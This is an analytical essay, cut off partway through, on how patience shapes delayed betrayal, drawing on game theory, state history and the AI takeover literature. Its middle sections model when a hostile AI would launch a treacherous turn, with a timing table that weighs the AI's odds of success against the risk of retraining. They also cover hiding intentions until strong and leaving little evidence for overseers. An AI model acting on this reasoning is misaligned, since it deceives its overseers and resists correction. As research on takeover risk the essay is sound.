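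The perpetuities rule and the 1800 law would have little effect on an artificial agent that controlled a company, because both restrict the instructions that people attach to property when they give it away. A company that owns its assets outright can reinvest its profits for centuries, and many companies are older than any human.

A spending requirement would address patience more directly. The United States generally requires private charitable foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. A foundation that spends 5% saves no more than a trader with a δ of 0.95, however patient its managers are. The same requirement would remove the patient trader's advantage in the example above, provided the agent gave the money up rather than paying it to another company it controlled.

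### Mortality as a reason to hurry

People may accept a bad deal or a large risk sooner because they are going to die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers this for the decision to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans. Suppose people now have 40 years left on average, and a successful launch would lower their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If failure would kill everyone at once, with probability x, an immediate launch lengthens life on average when

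(1−x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below about 97%. Bostrom does not treat this as a policy recommendation. The calculation covers only people who are already alive, and it compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the risk over time, a delay is often better, though usually one of a few years at most.

If an agent were already safe from ageing and a launch could not lengthen its expected life, it would have no reason to accept any risk for the sake of living longer. Patience makes an immediate gamble more attractive to people, because they place more value on the extra centuries they could gain. Discounting the future at 3% lowers the highest acceptable risk in the example from 97% to 44%. Patience has the opposite effect on an undying agent, because an agent with little impatience loses almost nothing by waiting until the risk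 is lower.

A difference in patience could weaken people's position in a negotiation. Suppose people with 40 years left, who discount the future only because they might die, bargain with an agent that discounts it at 0.1% a year. Their yearly risk of death is about 2.5%, so if offers follow each other quickly, Rubinstein's bargaining formula gives them 4% of the benefits and the agent 96%. An agent that could offer a treatment for ageing might obtain lasting concessions in return, without threatening anyone.

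People can reduce this disadvantage by negotiating through institutions that outlive them. A government that gave weight to future citizens would lose less by waiting than any individual. But its citizens would disagree about how long to wait. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and healthy, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. A patient agent could offer terms that appealed to the people in the greatest hurry.

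Longer human lives would reduce the pressure to hurry. In Bostrom's example, a medical advance cuts age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Longer lives would also get people better terms. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years, the people in the bargaining example would receive 58% of the benefits instead of 4%.

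## Long-delayed defection and the choice of when to strike

An agent that has grown rich while following the rules may still do better by breaking them later. The accumulation conjecture predicts such long-delayed defection, which can look exactly like lasting cooperation until it happens. Economists study it with reputation models, in which one player does not know what kind of player the other is. Patience alone does not explain why an agent would defect late rather than early or never, and these models help identify what else is needed.

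### Cooperating until near the end

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that a small doubt about whether the other player is selfish can keep cooperation from unravelling, even when both players know which round is last. In their model, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a fixed number of times and do not discount future payoffs. One player is probably selfish, but the other, the partner, thinks there is a small probability q that the first can only play tit-for-tat.

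If the selfish player defects against a cooperating partner, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player. Cooperation then unravels, and both defect in every remaining round. Early in the game, a defector would give up a lot of future cooperation for one good round, but near the end it has little left to lose. Kreps and colleagues proved that the selfish player is certain to play tit-for-tat as long as more than

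(2a − 4b + 2q)/q

rounds remain. Here a is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator and b is the payoff for cooperating with a defector, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0.

On this scale, Axelrod's payoffs become a = 2 and b = −0.5. If q is 10%, the selfish player imitates tit-for-tat while more than 62 rounds remain, whether the game lasts a hundred rounds or a million. If q is 1%, it does so while more than 602 remain. Kreps and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, so the first defection may come much later.

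The partner still thinks the other player is 90% or 99% likely to be selfish, because a selfish player and a tit-for-tat player have behaved identically so far. It can cooperate anyway because cooperating is in its interest until the end is near. The result holds even if the partner knows that the other player is selfish, as long as the other player is not sure that the partner knows. The selfish player then keeps imitating tit-for-tat, and the partner acts as if it believes the imitation.

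Andreoni and Miller tested this model experimentally in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is also possible without a hidden type, if the players' shared knowledge of the number of rounds is very slightly incomplete.

### When the victim gains from the deception

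A late betrayal does not always leave the victim worse off. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, give an example in which a board fills a post for five terms. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 units a term to the board, while a more able candidate is worth 1 unit under a good policy and nothing under a bad one. The board thinks there is a one in three chance the able candidate is sincere and will always choose the good policy. A hostile candidate gains 1 unit a term by choosing the bad policy, but values holding the post at 2 units a term.

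For a single term, the board would choose the safe candidate. Over five terms, there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the able candidate for at least the first four. If the able candidate is hostile, it chooses the good policy for three terms, switches to the bad policy in the fourth with probability one half, and would certainly choose the bad policy in the fifth. The board's estimate of the probability that the candidate is sincere stays at one third through the first three terms, because both types behave well. Good behaviour in the fourth term raises it to one half.

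Even if the able candidate is hostile, the board receives about 3.9 units on average over the five terms. It would have received 2.5 if it had known about the hostility from the start and chosen the safe candidate every time. This result depends on a betrayal doing no more harm than one bad term. A board that could lose everything in the fifth term would have much more reason to find out early whether the able candidate is hostile.

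### Waiting for higher stakes

A betrayal can also come late because the agent is waiting for a better opportunity. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models people deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. As Salonen and Wiberg summarise it, an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend, and a partnership lasts until someone exploits the other's trust. Morris (1997) writes that the bad adviser in this kind of model sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. If some decisions matter much more than others, a hostile adviser does best to tell the truth about small matters and save its lie for a large one.

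Patience determines how large. Suppose a hostile adviser can lie only once, because nobody will trust it afterwards, and gains nothing from honest advice except the chance to lie later. Its possible gain from lying varies at random from year to year, with an average of 1 unit, and follows an exponential distribution, so that large gains are rare. The adviser should lie as soon as the gain exceeds a threshold s, which satisfies

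s × e^s = 1/ρ,

where ρ is its discount rate.

| Discount rate | Gain for which the adviser will lie | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.2 units | 9 years |
| 1% | 3.4 units | 30 years |
| 0.1% | 5.2 units | 190 years |

A long record of good advice on small matters would therefore be weak evidence of how a patient adviser would behave when much more was at stake.

Concern for reputation can also distort the behaviour of honest advisers. In Morris's model, an adviser who shares the decision maker's aims may hold back true advice that a biased adviser would also have given, when the present decision matters little compared with being believed later. A well-meaning AI system might likewise keep quiet about a minor problem because raising it would look self-serving.

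### What a patient player gains from a reputation

A patient player can also profit from never betraying anyone. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player that would benefit from binding itself to a fixed course of action, such as always selling good products, but cannot. Others think there is some chance, however small, that it will always act this way. Levine and Fudenberg proved that as δ approaches 1, the player's payoff in any equilibrium is at least about as high as if it could bind itself.

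*Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out the proof for a player who meets a series of one-time partners. The proof works by counting the rounds in which a partner can wrongly doubt the player. Suppose each customer trusts a seller who seems at least 50% likely to be honest this time. Whenever a customer doubts the seller and the seller turns out to be honest, the estimated probability that the seller is always honest more than doubles. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most six times if the estimate starts at 1%, and at most 19 times if it starts at one in a million. With a discount rate of 5% a round, six rounds without trust would lose the seller about 25% of the value of full trust. With a rate of 0.1%, the loss would be only 0.6%.

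The seller must be able to show its honesty even to customers who do not trust it, because an agent that nobody gives a chance to act may never be able to prove itself. Levine and Fudenberg modify their result for games of this kind. The most profitable reputation may also be an aggressive one. In a standard example, a chain store fights every competitor that enters its market, even at a loss, to scare off later ones.

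The result can fail when the partner is long-lived too. Wolitzky explains that a patient partner might suspect the other player of behaving well only until it is trusted, then defecting. No amount of good behaviour before that point can remove the suspicion. Two undying agents could therefore find it harder to win each other's trust than to win the trust of passing customers.

An agent can earn a high payoff from its reputation without always being honest. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) analyses a patient seller who always gains by betraying its buyers. In every equilibrium that is best for the seller, its behaviour changes over time.

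*Fooling Some of the People Some of the Time* (Mell, 2015) studies partners who know much less. Each newcomer hears about one of the long-lived player's past actions, picked at random from a shared memory, and expects the same treatment. With Axelrod's payoffs and a memory of 100 actions, Mell's equations imply that the player never builds a reputation if its discount rate is above 3% a round, and always cooperates if the rate is below 0.5%. At rates in between, it cooperates to improve a poor reputation and betrays partners once its reputation is good, so it keeps returning to betrayal. The most patient player is the most trustworthy here because each betrayal brings only a small, temporary gain and damages its reputation with later partners.

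### How false reputations wear away

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) showed in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that a player cannot keep up certain false reputations for ever. Their result applies when partners see only noisy evidence of what the player does and the player could gain in a single round by departing from the behaviour it is known for.

A good reputation makes cheating less risky. If partners are 99% sure that an agent is honest, and then see a bad result that is twice as likely when it cheats, they will still be 98% sure. The agent can therefore cheat occasionally without much damage to its reputation. Wolitzky explains that these lapses may be rare but they never stop, so partners eventually work out what kind of agent they are dealing with.

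A false reputation that eventually disappears may still last a very long time. An agent's total payoff depends mostly on roughly the first 1/(1−δ) rounds, or about a thousand rounds when the discount factor δ is 0.999. The reputation could serve a patient agent well throughout that period and disappear only later.

False reputations can last indefinitely if partners' information goes out of date. This can happen when the player's type occasionally changes without anyone noticing, so that old evidence never settles what type the player is now. Updating an AI system under the same name might have this effect. Information also goes out of date when partners remember only recent rounds. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, trust grows with the time since the last exploitation, and the player always exploits its partner once its remembered record is clean. It then rebuilds trust and repeats the cycle.

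### The treacherous turn

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that an AI system with hostile goals would cooperate while it was weak enough for people to stop, then attack without warning once it was strong enough to win. He called this the treacherous turn. Unlike most betrayals in the reputation models, a successful treacherous turn would leave people with no later round in which to respond.

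In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that an argument for expecting this must assume that the system chooses its actions by comparing plans, carries out a plan consistently, and understands the world well enough to consider a takeover. He thinks existing AI agents already meet many of these conditions and that developers are working towards most of the rest, since a system that could run a company would need similar abilities.

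The system must also care about the consequences of its actions over a time horizon long enough to gain power and use it. A system that wants only to finish a coding task within ten minutes may have no time to acquire extra computers, however useful they would be. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems with unlimited time horizons, but some useful tasks, such as helping a company grow over five years, need fairly long ones. An unlimited horizon could arise by accident, for instance if a system learned to avoid causing harm even in the distant future.

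A takeover must also look better to the system than its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the system to an employee who could steal $10 million but has only an even chance of getting away with it. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, wants the money, objects to stealing and fears getting caught. These questions don't arise in the classic argument, which assumes the system has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. A system that could take over easily and in many ways would have little reason to fear failure, so even a weak preference for control could be enough to motivate it. Carlsmith finds this worryingly plausible for superintelligent systems, but thinks people may be able to prevent it.

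For the attack to come late, the system's chance of winning must also improve as it waits, and it must lose little by waiting. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that people would come to depend on the system for infrastructure, security and important decisions, until they could hardly resist it. He adds that the system might be effectively immortal, so even decades might seem unimportant to it.

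But as earlier sections showed, an agent that does not age may still be impatient, and its goal may not last as long as its software. Waiting also helps the agent only if its power grows faster than that of its opponents, who may have newer AI systems of their own.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting may be dangerous for a hostile system, because its developers are likely to keep changing it. If the system already behaves as its trainers want, whatever its real goal, further training doesn't specifically push against that goal, but it doesn't protect it either. The goal could change as a side effect, which could be as bad as deletion for a system that cares only about its present goal. Developers might also discover better safety training, or replace the model with a newer one, as they often do within two years.

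Such a system has to weigh its improving odds of success against the growing risk of losing its chance. It might attack as soon as it had a reasonable prospect of succeeding. The first takeover attempts could then come from weaker systems than in the treacherous turn scenario, and people would have a better chance of defeating them. After surviving one attempt, people would still have to prevent stronger ones.

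This argument for early attacks has several weaknesses. A system might learn to protect its goal from training before it was strong enough to attack, and then training would give it no reason to hurry. It might also accept small changes to its goal, though these could add up to a large one, and each new version of the system might object only to further changes. A system without a stable goal would have little reason to fear retraining, but also less reason to plan a takeover.

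Besides attacking or waiting, an AI system could trade with people, ask for legal rights, or argue publicly for its values in writing that might outlast it. A system weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably consider these options before a risky takeover. They also require less deception, since the system would be admitting that its aims differ from people's.

Early systems may misjudge their chances. Some might attack too soon through overconfidence, and others might wait too long. A system with a real chance of taking over would probably reason well about the world in general, but it might reason badly about how its own goals would change, because ordinary tasks give it little practice at this.

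If many hostile systems would attack early, years without an attack would be some evidence that a system is not hostile. Those years would be no evidence of its aims if every hostile system would wait patiently.

### A timing example

A simple calculation shows how patience and hazard affect the timing. Suppose an agent can attack once. Success is worth 1 and failure is worth 0, and if it attacks t years from now, its chance of success is

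p(t) = 0.9 − 0.8e^(−0.2t).

The chance is 10% now, 61% after five years and 79% after ten, and it levels off just below 90%. Let r be the agent's discount rate plus its yearly hazard rate, which includes the risks of retraining, replacement and discovery. Today, an attack at time t is worth p(t) × e^(−rt). The agent should wait as long as its chance of success is growing by more than r a year in proportional terms, and attack when growth slows to that rate. This happens when

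e^(−0.2t) = 0.9r/(0.16 + 0.8r).

The last column of the table compares the best attack with a settlement that is worth 0.3 today and permanently rules out an attack.

| Discount plus hazard rate | Best time to attack | Chance of success then | Value today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26 years | 90% | 0.87 | Attack later |
| 2% | 11 years | 82% | 0.65 | Attack later |
| 10% | 5 years | 60% | 0.37 | Attack later |
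| 20% | 3 years | 45% | 0.25 | Settle |
| 50% | 1 year | 26% | 0.15 | Settle |

If the combined rate is zero, there is no best time to strike, because waiting another year always improves the odds slightly. Noor and Payró (2026), in *Deception Under the Veil of Noise*, model a predator that does not discount the future and whose chance of catching its prey can always improve. They allow it to attack after infinitely many rounds. Without that option, the predator would have no best time to attack a prey that never became wary.

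An undying agent that faced a 50% hazard rate from retraining would prefer the settlement, but if it did attack, it would attack early. The agent switches from attacking to settling when the combined rate rises above about 15%.

The settlement works only if it is binding. Suppose the agent instead received a yearly income worth 0.3 in total and remained free to attack. At a combined rate of 2%, it would collect the income for 13 years and then attack. At 50%, it would plan to attack after three years, but if the whole rate came from hazard, it would have only about a 21% chance of surviving that long. The income would have to be worth at least 0.9 for the agent never to gain by attacking.

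A worse outcome after failure would also delay the attack. If the agent lost 0.5 by failing, then at a combined rate of 50% it would wait more than three years, until it had an even chance of success.

Extreme patience adds little delay. When the combined rate is already low, cutting it to a tenth delays the attack by only about 12 years, because the odds of success have almost stopped improving by then. An agent would wait for centuries only if its power kept growing for that long. But if power grew ten times more slowly in the example, an agent with a combined rate of 2% would do best to attack after 29 years, with a 45% chance of success. That would be worth only 0.25 today, so the agent would accept the settlement.

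### Why an attack would come late

An agent will attack late only if waiting is worthwhile at first and later stops being so. The cause could be a last date, a hazard, stakes that rise and then stop rising, or power that levels off.

Many commercial AI models do have a last date, because developers announce their retirement dates. In the timing example, an agent with a combined rate of 2% and five years until retirement would attack just before retiring, with a 61% chance of success. With only a year left, its chance would be 24%, so it would settle. A last date matters much less to an agent that expects its successor to pursue the same goal.

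Every AI system faces hazards, and the largest may be the risk that retraining will change its goal. These hazards give a hostile system a reason to attack eventually, but a large hazard makes it attack early or settle.

A successful attack is likely to become more valuable as people give AI systems more important work. If that value grew by 1.5% a year in the timing example, an agent with a combined rate of 2% would wait 18 years instead of 11. If it grew by 2% a year forever, the agent would have no best time to attack.

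It is less clear whether an AI system's power would level off. AI systems are improving quickly, but a particular model's basic abilities stay largely fixed unless its developer trains it further. Its access and influence may grow for a while, but newer models and better defences could then reduce its chance of success. The best time for such a model to attack would be before its power peaked, perhaps within months of its release. A system, or a line of successors, would plausibly wait decades only if it kept the same goal through many updates and kept gaining power relative to everyone else.

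## What the time horizons of states show

No artificial agent has existed long enough to show whether it would keep an agreement for decades and then break it. Some states have existed for centuries, which makes them the usual comparison for an agent without a natural lifespan. A state does not age, and no authority above it can force it to keep its promises. But states can cease to exist, and the leaders who decide for them often hold office for only a few years.

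### How long states last

In *When States Die*, Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012) define state death as the formal loss of control over foreign policy. By this definition East Germany died in 1990, although its land and people are still there. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal notes that half the countries on a map of 1816 no longer exist. If they had disappeared at a constant rate over two centuries, each country's risk of disappearing would have been about 0.35% a year, slightly above the risk of death for an American man of 40.

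The hazard has changed over time, however. *State Death in the International System* (Fazal, 2004) reports that conquest and occupation almost stopped ending states after 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of other countries restored Kuwait's independence within seven months.

Before that, the most vulnerable states were buffers, which lie between two rivals. Each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. This commitment problem between the rivals harms a third party. A small operator between the two agents on the power grid might be in the same danger, even if its own intentions were peaceful.

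Counts of state death also omit groups that held territory but were never recognised as states. In a note on a book by Douglas Lemke, Gleditsch writes that Lemke tracks such groups from 1810 onwards and finds that many explanations of state death apply to them too. Studying only recognised states probably makes large political organisations look more likely to survive than they are.

A leader's hold on office is usually much less secure than the state's survival. A leader who has a 20% chance of losing office each year and cares only about their own time in power would give a payoff 50 years away about 0.001% of its full weight. A state can therefore last for centuries while its government looks only a few years ahead.

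### Fear and the hope of later dealings

Scholars of international relations disagree about how long-lived states use their patience. Realists hold that states compete for power because nobody else will protect them. John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that great powers can never be certain of each other's intentions, and that each tries to become the strongest state in its region because that is the safest position.

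States in Mearsheimer's theory consider the long term, but this makes them more cautious. A state that expects to exist in 50 years has to worry about what its neighbour will want by then, since the neighbour may have a new government and a larger army. The prospect of future dealings does little to reassure a state that might not survive to take part in them.

Institutionalists such as Robert Keohane hold that self-interested states can cooperate if they have good information about each other and expect to keep meeting. In a 1985 article, Axelrod and Keohane listed four things that help the shadow of the future support cooperation: long time horizons, stakes of a regular size, reliable information about what others do, and quick feedback when others change course. International organisations can provide some of this information. Tingley notes that institutionalists also recommend splitting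 a bargain into stages or linking separate issues, so that each side has more to lose by cheating.

These views correspond roughly to the accumulation and reciprocity conjectures, and they differ mainly over how often one defection can end the game. The outbreak of war in 1914 can support both. Stephen Van Evera, whom Tingley quotes, argued that the shadow of the future was short then because many Europeans expected a war or a shift in power to settle control of the continent soon. But he also described governments worrying about who would control Europe in the long run, which implies a long shadow. A government may discount the future very little and still expect cooperation to end soon.

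Fazal found only a weak link between a state's power and its survival, which is a problem for realists. If power adds little safety, seeking it for safety is a poor strategy, though states might still do so out of fear. Fazal attributes much of the decline of conquest after 1945 to changing norms about conquest, and nuclear weapons and American power may also have contributed. The decline therefore doesn't show that institutionalists are right either.

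### Roving and stationary bandits

Patience also affects how a ruler treats people who cannot fight back. The economist Mancur Olson developed a theory of this in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his subjects heavily every year but used his army to suppress bandits, including a large roving band led by a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

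Olson explained the preference by comparing roving bandits with a "stationary bandit" who settles down and rules. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit who expects to stay takes only part of what people produce, because they will produce more if they can keep the rest. He also gains from spending on order and other public goods. If he collects a third of all income in tax, he will keep spending on them until another dollar would raise national income by less than three dollars.

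A stationary bandit with a short time horizon goes back to plunder. Suppose an olive grove pays the ruler 4 units of tax at the end of each year, or he can seize it and sell the timber for 40. If he feels no impatience but has a chance h of losing power each year, the future taxes are worth

4(1−h)/h.

At a risk of 5% they are worth 76 units, so he leaves the grove alone. At 20% they are worth 16, so he cuts it down. The choice changes at a risk of about 9%. Olson also expected insecure rulers to print money, repudiate their debts and stop enforcing long contracts.

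In this theory, even a patient ruler is selfish and sets taxes at whatever level brings in the most revenue. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. An equally selfish voting majority would choose a lower tax because it also earns income in the market. Suppose the tax rate that maximises revenue is one third. The last dollar of tax then reduces national income by three dollars, so the ruler loses one dollar of other tax revenue and breaks even. A majority that earned a third of national income would lose two dollars, one in tax revenue and one in earnings. People are therefore safer when whoever sets taxes shares directly in their losses than when the ruler is only patient.

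A ruler also gains less from having a long horizon if his subjects doubt that he has one. No judge can hold an absolute ruler to a promise not to seize property, so people invest less than they would if they trusted him. Olson thought this helped explain why subjects wished their kings a long life and accepted dynasties, since a king who cares about his heir has reason to plan beyond his own death.

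The theory assumes that the ruler wants revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximisers. Both ruled for more than 25 years, and their policies starved millions of their subjects. A patient ruler may also deliberately hold back development if richer subjects would be better able to remove him.

### Do secure rulers plunder less?

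Olson and three colleagues tested the theory on data from 1969 to 1990 in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996). They used a ruler's time in power so far as a stand-in for how long the ruler expected to stay. Coup records from 1948 to 1982 support this choice. Autocrats faced a coup attempt in 32% of first years in power and 20% of second years, but the rate was below 10% for most years after the sixth.

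One of their six measures of property rights was an index from 0 to 50, built from ratings sold to foreign investors. It covered the risk of expropriation, broken contracts, corruption and similar problems, with higher scores for safer countries. The table shows the scores their estimates predict for a country with an income of $2,500 per person in 1980:

| What has lasted | 2 years | 10 years | 25 years |
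|---|---|---|---|
| One autocrat's rule | 16.7 | 18.8 | 20.1 |
| Rule by one family, party or similar group | 13.9 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| A democratic system | 6.3 | 14.8 | 19.7 |

Scores rise with time in all three rows, but only modestly for individual autocrats. Tenure, income and calendar year together explained about a tenth of the variation among autocrats on this index. Autocrats who had ruled longer also did better on the other five measures, but the relationship was statistically significant for only three of the six measures.

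The pattern was stronger within countries. Five of the six measures improved significantly the longer an autocrat stayed in power, but one did so for democratic leaders. Clague and colleagues concluded that property rights in a lasting democracy depend on courts and elections rather than on the leader's time horizon. This supports the earlier point that an institution with short-lived members can be a reliable partner.

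It is harder to tell whether security made the autocrats behave better. Good policies might have kept them in power, or capable rulers might have both lasted longer and governed better. The researchers tried to rule out the first possibility by predicting tenure from the ruler's age on taking office and the previous ruler's tenure. Only two of the six results were then statistically significant, and one of those was the opposite of what they expected. They addressed the second possibility by accounting for how long each autocrat eventually lasted. Time in power so far still had the expected effect on five of the six measures. The evidence fits Olson's theory but leaves much doubt about cause and effect.

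A later study, *Property rights in dictatorships*, found that monarchies protected property better than other dictatorships. It attributed this partly to dynastic succession, which gives both the ruler and the elite more confidence about their future.

### A rising power that waited

Models of preventive war predict conflict when one state grows stronger and its rival is patient. The political scientist David Edelstein, in *Over the Horizon*, examined four historical cases of rising powers and found more cooperation than these models suggest. Established powers often put off dealing with a distant threat because acting now would take resources and the rising power's intentions are uncertain. Meanwhile, they can profit from trade or concentrate on more urgent dangers. A rising power with a longer horizon also has reason to cooperate, since early aggression could provoke others to stop its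 growth.

Germany in the 1920s is one of Edelstein's cases. The Treaty of Versailles had limited its army to 100,000 men and given some of its territory to Poland. Edelstein explained in a post published by Zeringue (2017) that Britain was preoccupied with its economy, while the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, saw that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term aims. He therefore tried to reassure other governments. In the Locarno treaties of October 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, and it joined the League of Nations the next year. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years ahead of schedule.

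Stresemann had not given up on changing Germany's eastern border. In a private letter of September 1925, reproduced in Alpha History's *Stresemann on German admittance to the League of Nations (1925)*, he listed the recovery of Danzig and the Polish corridor among Germany's great tasks. He regretted that Germany lacked the military force to choose between east and west, and wrote that its policy would be "finesse".

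There are reasons to doubt that the letter was a plan for long-delayed defection, though it looks like one. Stresemann wrote it to the former crown prince, and The Weimar Republic's *September 1925*, a chronology, suggests that he was trying to win right-wing support for Locarno. The aim was also public. The Evening Post's *GERMAN FRONTIERS* (1925) reported that he told parliament in May that Germany would not accept the eastern frontiers as permanent, though it did not wish to change them by force even if it could. Historians still disagree about whether Locarno was a real peace or a truce between incompatible ambitions, as *Stresemann and Locarno* (2008) describes.

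Stresemann died in 1929, so nobody can know what he would have done with a stronger Germany. Hitler took power in 1933, sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and invaded Poland in 1939. The countries that had eased the pressure on a patient Germany then faced a much more aggressive one. Edelstein considers Stresemann's sincerity less important than the effect of his reassurances, since other governments relaxed their restrictions either way. Even if he was sincere, relaxing them may have been a mistake, because Germany's goals could change after it had recovered its strength.

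Patient rising powers treat declining ones in different ways. According to *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, a Texas National Security Review discussion of Joshua Shifrinson's book, the Soviet Union spent longer than historians had thought supporting Britain's efforts to remain a great power after 1945. The United States, by contrast, used the Soviet Union's later collapse to make lasting gains in Europe.

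### "Hide and bide"

China is the most disputed recent example of a patient rising power. Around 1990, Deng Xiaoping gave Chinese officials a guideline usually translated as "hide your capabilities and bide your time".

In *The Long Game* (2021), Rush Doshi used Communist Party speeches and documents to argue that this was part of a strategy to displace American power. In his reading, the guideline depended on the balance of power. While China was much weaker than the United States, it would avoid confrontation and quietly reduce American influence over it. After the financial crisis of 2008, China's leaders judged that the gap had narrowed and began to build their own influence more openly.

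Critics read both the phrase and the strategy differently. Michael Swaine argued in 2010 that the guideline mainly concerned diplomacy, and that Chinese analysts usually understood it as advice to stay modest and avoid commitments that would distract from development at home. In *What Does China Want?* (2025), David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argued that China's aims are limited, have changed little and focus on its borders and internal stability.

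Behaviour alone cannot settle this dispute. A state waiting to challenge a rival and a state busy with its own development would both have kept a low profile in the 1990s, much as a selfish player and a tit-for-tat player behave the same way until near the end of the game. China's later assertiveness doesn't settle it either. Writing for Good Authority in 2018, Edelstein accepted that China had patiently concealed its long-term intentions, but suggested that domestic political pressure, growing capabilities and provocation by other states might explain the change. The best evidence of a long-term plan would be a document written in advance that specified when the waiting should end, which is why so much of the dispute is about how to read the Party's texts.

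American policy can also be read in more than one way. Edelstein saw trade with China as a pragmatic short-term choice. Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate* contrasts this with the view, which it associates with Mearsheimer, that the trade came from naive hopes of changing China. Edelstein expected lasting competition once the United States began to look further ahead and China became less patient.

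### The difficulty of measuring a horizon

All these accounts need a way to measure how far ahead a government looks. In his Modern War Institute review, *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon*, Albert Wolf objected that Edelstein's book does not offer one. Without an independent measure, a historian may infer from leaders' cooperation that they were short-sighted, and then use their short-sightedness to explain the cooperation.

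David Bearce, Katharine Floros and Heather McKibben tried to measure the shadow of the future in 2009. As Tingley reports, they assumed it was longer between two states that belonged to many of the same international organisations, had fast-growing economies and did not face elections soon. Tingley welcomed the attempt but doubted that these indicators isolate the shadow of the future. Fast growth may make future trade more valuable, but it can also shift the balance of power. States that already get on well may be more likely to join the same organisations.

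Fearon suggested that the shadow of the future should be long between neighbouring states, because they are bound to keep dealing with each other. But neighbours can also invade each other more easily, so a study that compared them with distant states would mix the effects of patience and opportunity.

Other work has done more to clarify the theory than to measure time horizons. Philip Streich and Jack Levy pointed out in 2007 that patience encourages a declining state to fight but supports cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. To predict peace or war from a state's patience, researchers would therefore also need to measure how power was changing. Monica Toft argued the same year that differences between the two sides' time horizons could help cause civil wars.

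Fearon, Levy and Tingley acknowledged that time horizons are hard to measure. Fearon noted that many things affect how a leadership values present and future benefits. Levy doubted that anyone could easily study leaders' horizons outside a laboratory, and Tingley ran an experiment partly for that reason. It is also unclear whose horizon to measure. Edelstein said in an interview (Georgetown College's *Summer Reading*, 2018) that he did not know whether a time horizon belongs to a state or to its leader.

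### From states to artificial agents

The historical record is probably most useful for what it suggests about insecurity and shifting power. An artificial agent that expected to keep control of a power grid would have Olson's reason to maintain it, while one that expected to lose control would have a reason to exploit it quickly. People might also put off dealing with a distant threat from such an agent while they profited from its work, as established powers have often done with rising ones.

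Olson's argument applies less well to an agent that does not need people. Feng protected his subjects partly because they produced what he taxed. An agent that could run mines, factories and power stations with machines would lose little revenue if people became poorer, so its patience would not protect them.

A state's leaders die or lose office while the state continues, but an artificial agent may have no such leader inside it. If its goal stayed the same, its agreements would not be at risk from a change of leader, and its hostile plans would not lapse with a leader's death. Retraining could still turn the agent's resources to different aims under the same name, as happened to Germany when Hitler replaced the Weimar governments. But outsiders, rather than rivals within the agent, would usually make that change.

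A developer can also copy an agent, alter it or switch it off, often without resistance, and no state has such powers over another. There is no norm against retiring a model comparable to the norm against conquest. For now, most artificial agents operate under companies and courts that can enforce agreements about their use. The realist picture of states with no authority above them would fit only an agent that had escaped this control.

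States, like software agents, can sometimes return after being eliminated. Russia, Prussia and Austria finished dividing Poland between them in 1795, and it became an independent state again in 1918 because its people had kept its language and the idea of a Polish state alive. An agent could be restored from a stored copy after just as long, even if nobody remembered its goals.

Governments also have to explain themselves to colleagues, voters and allies, which makes a long deception difficult. Stresemann had to reassure foreign governments and German nationalists at the same time, and left speeches and letters that historians can compare. A single artificial agent might not have to persuade anyone to join its plan, so it could leave less evidence, unless its operators could read its reasoning or the messages its copies send each other.

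## How current language models weigh the future

Researchers can study how language models weigh the future by designing choices for them and repeating them thousands of times. In one kind of experiment, models play repeated games in which the researchers vary the chance of another round. In another, models choose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later.

### When a game may end at any moment

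In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in prisoner's dilemma tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Each of the main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. In each of five phases, every player played every other, and the more successful players gained copies while the others lost them. Before every move, a model received the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after that round. It then wrote a short explanation and chose its move.

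| Chance of ending after each round | Continuation probability | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | GPT-4o mini: cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

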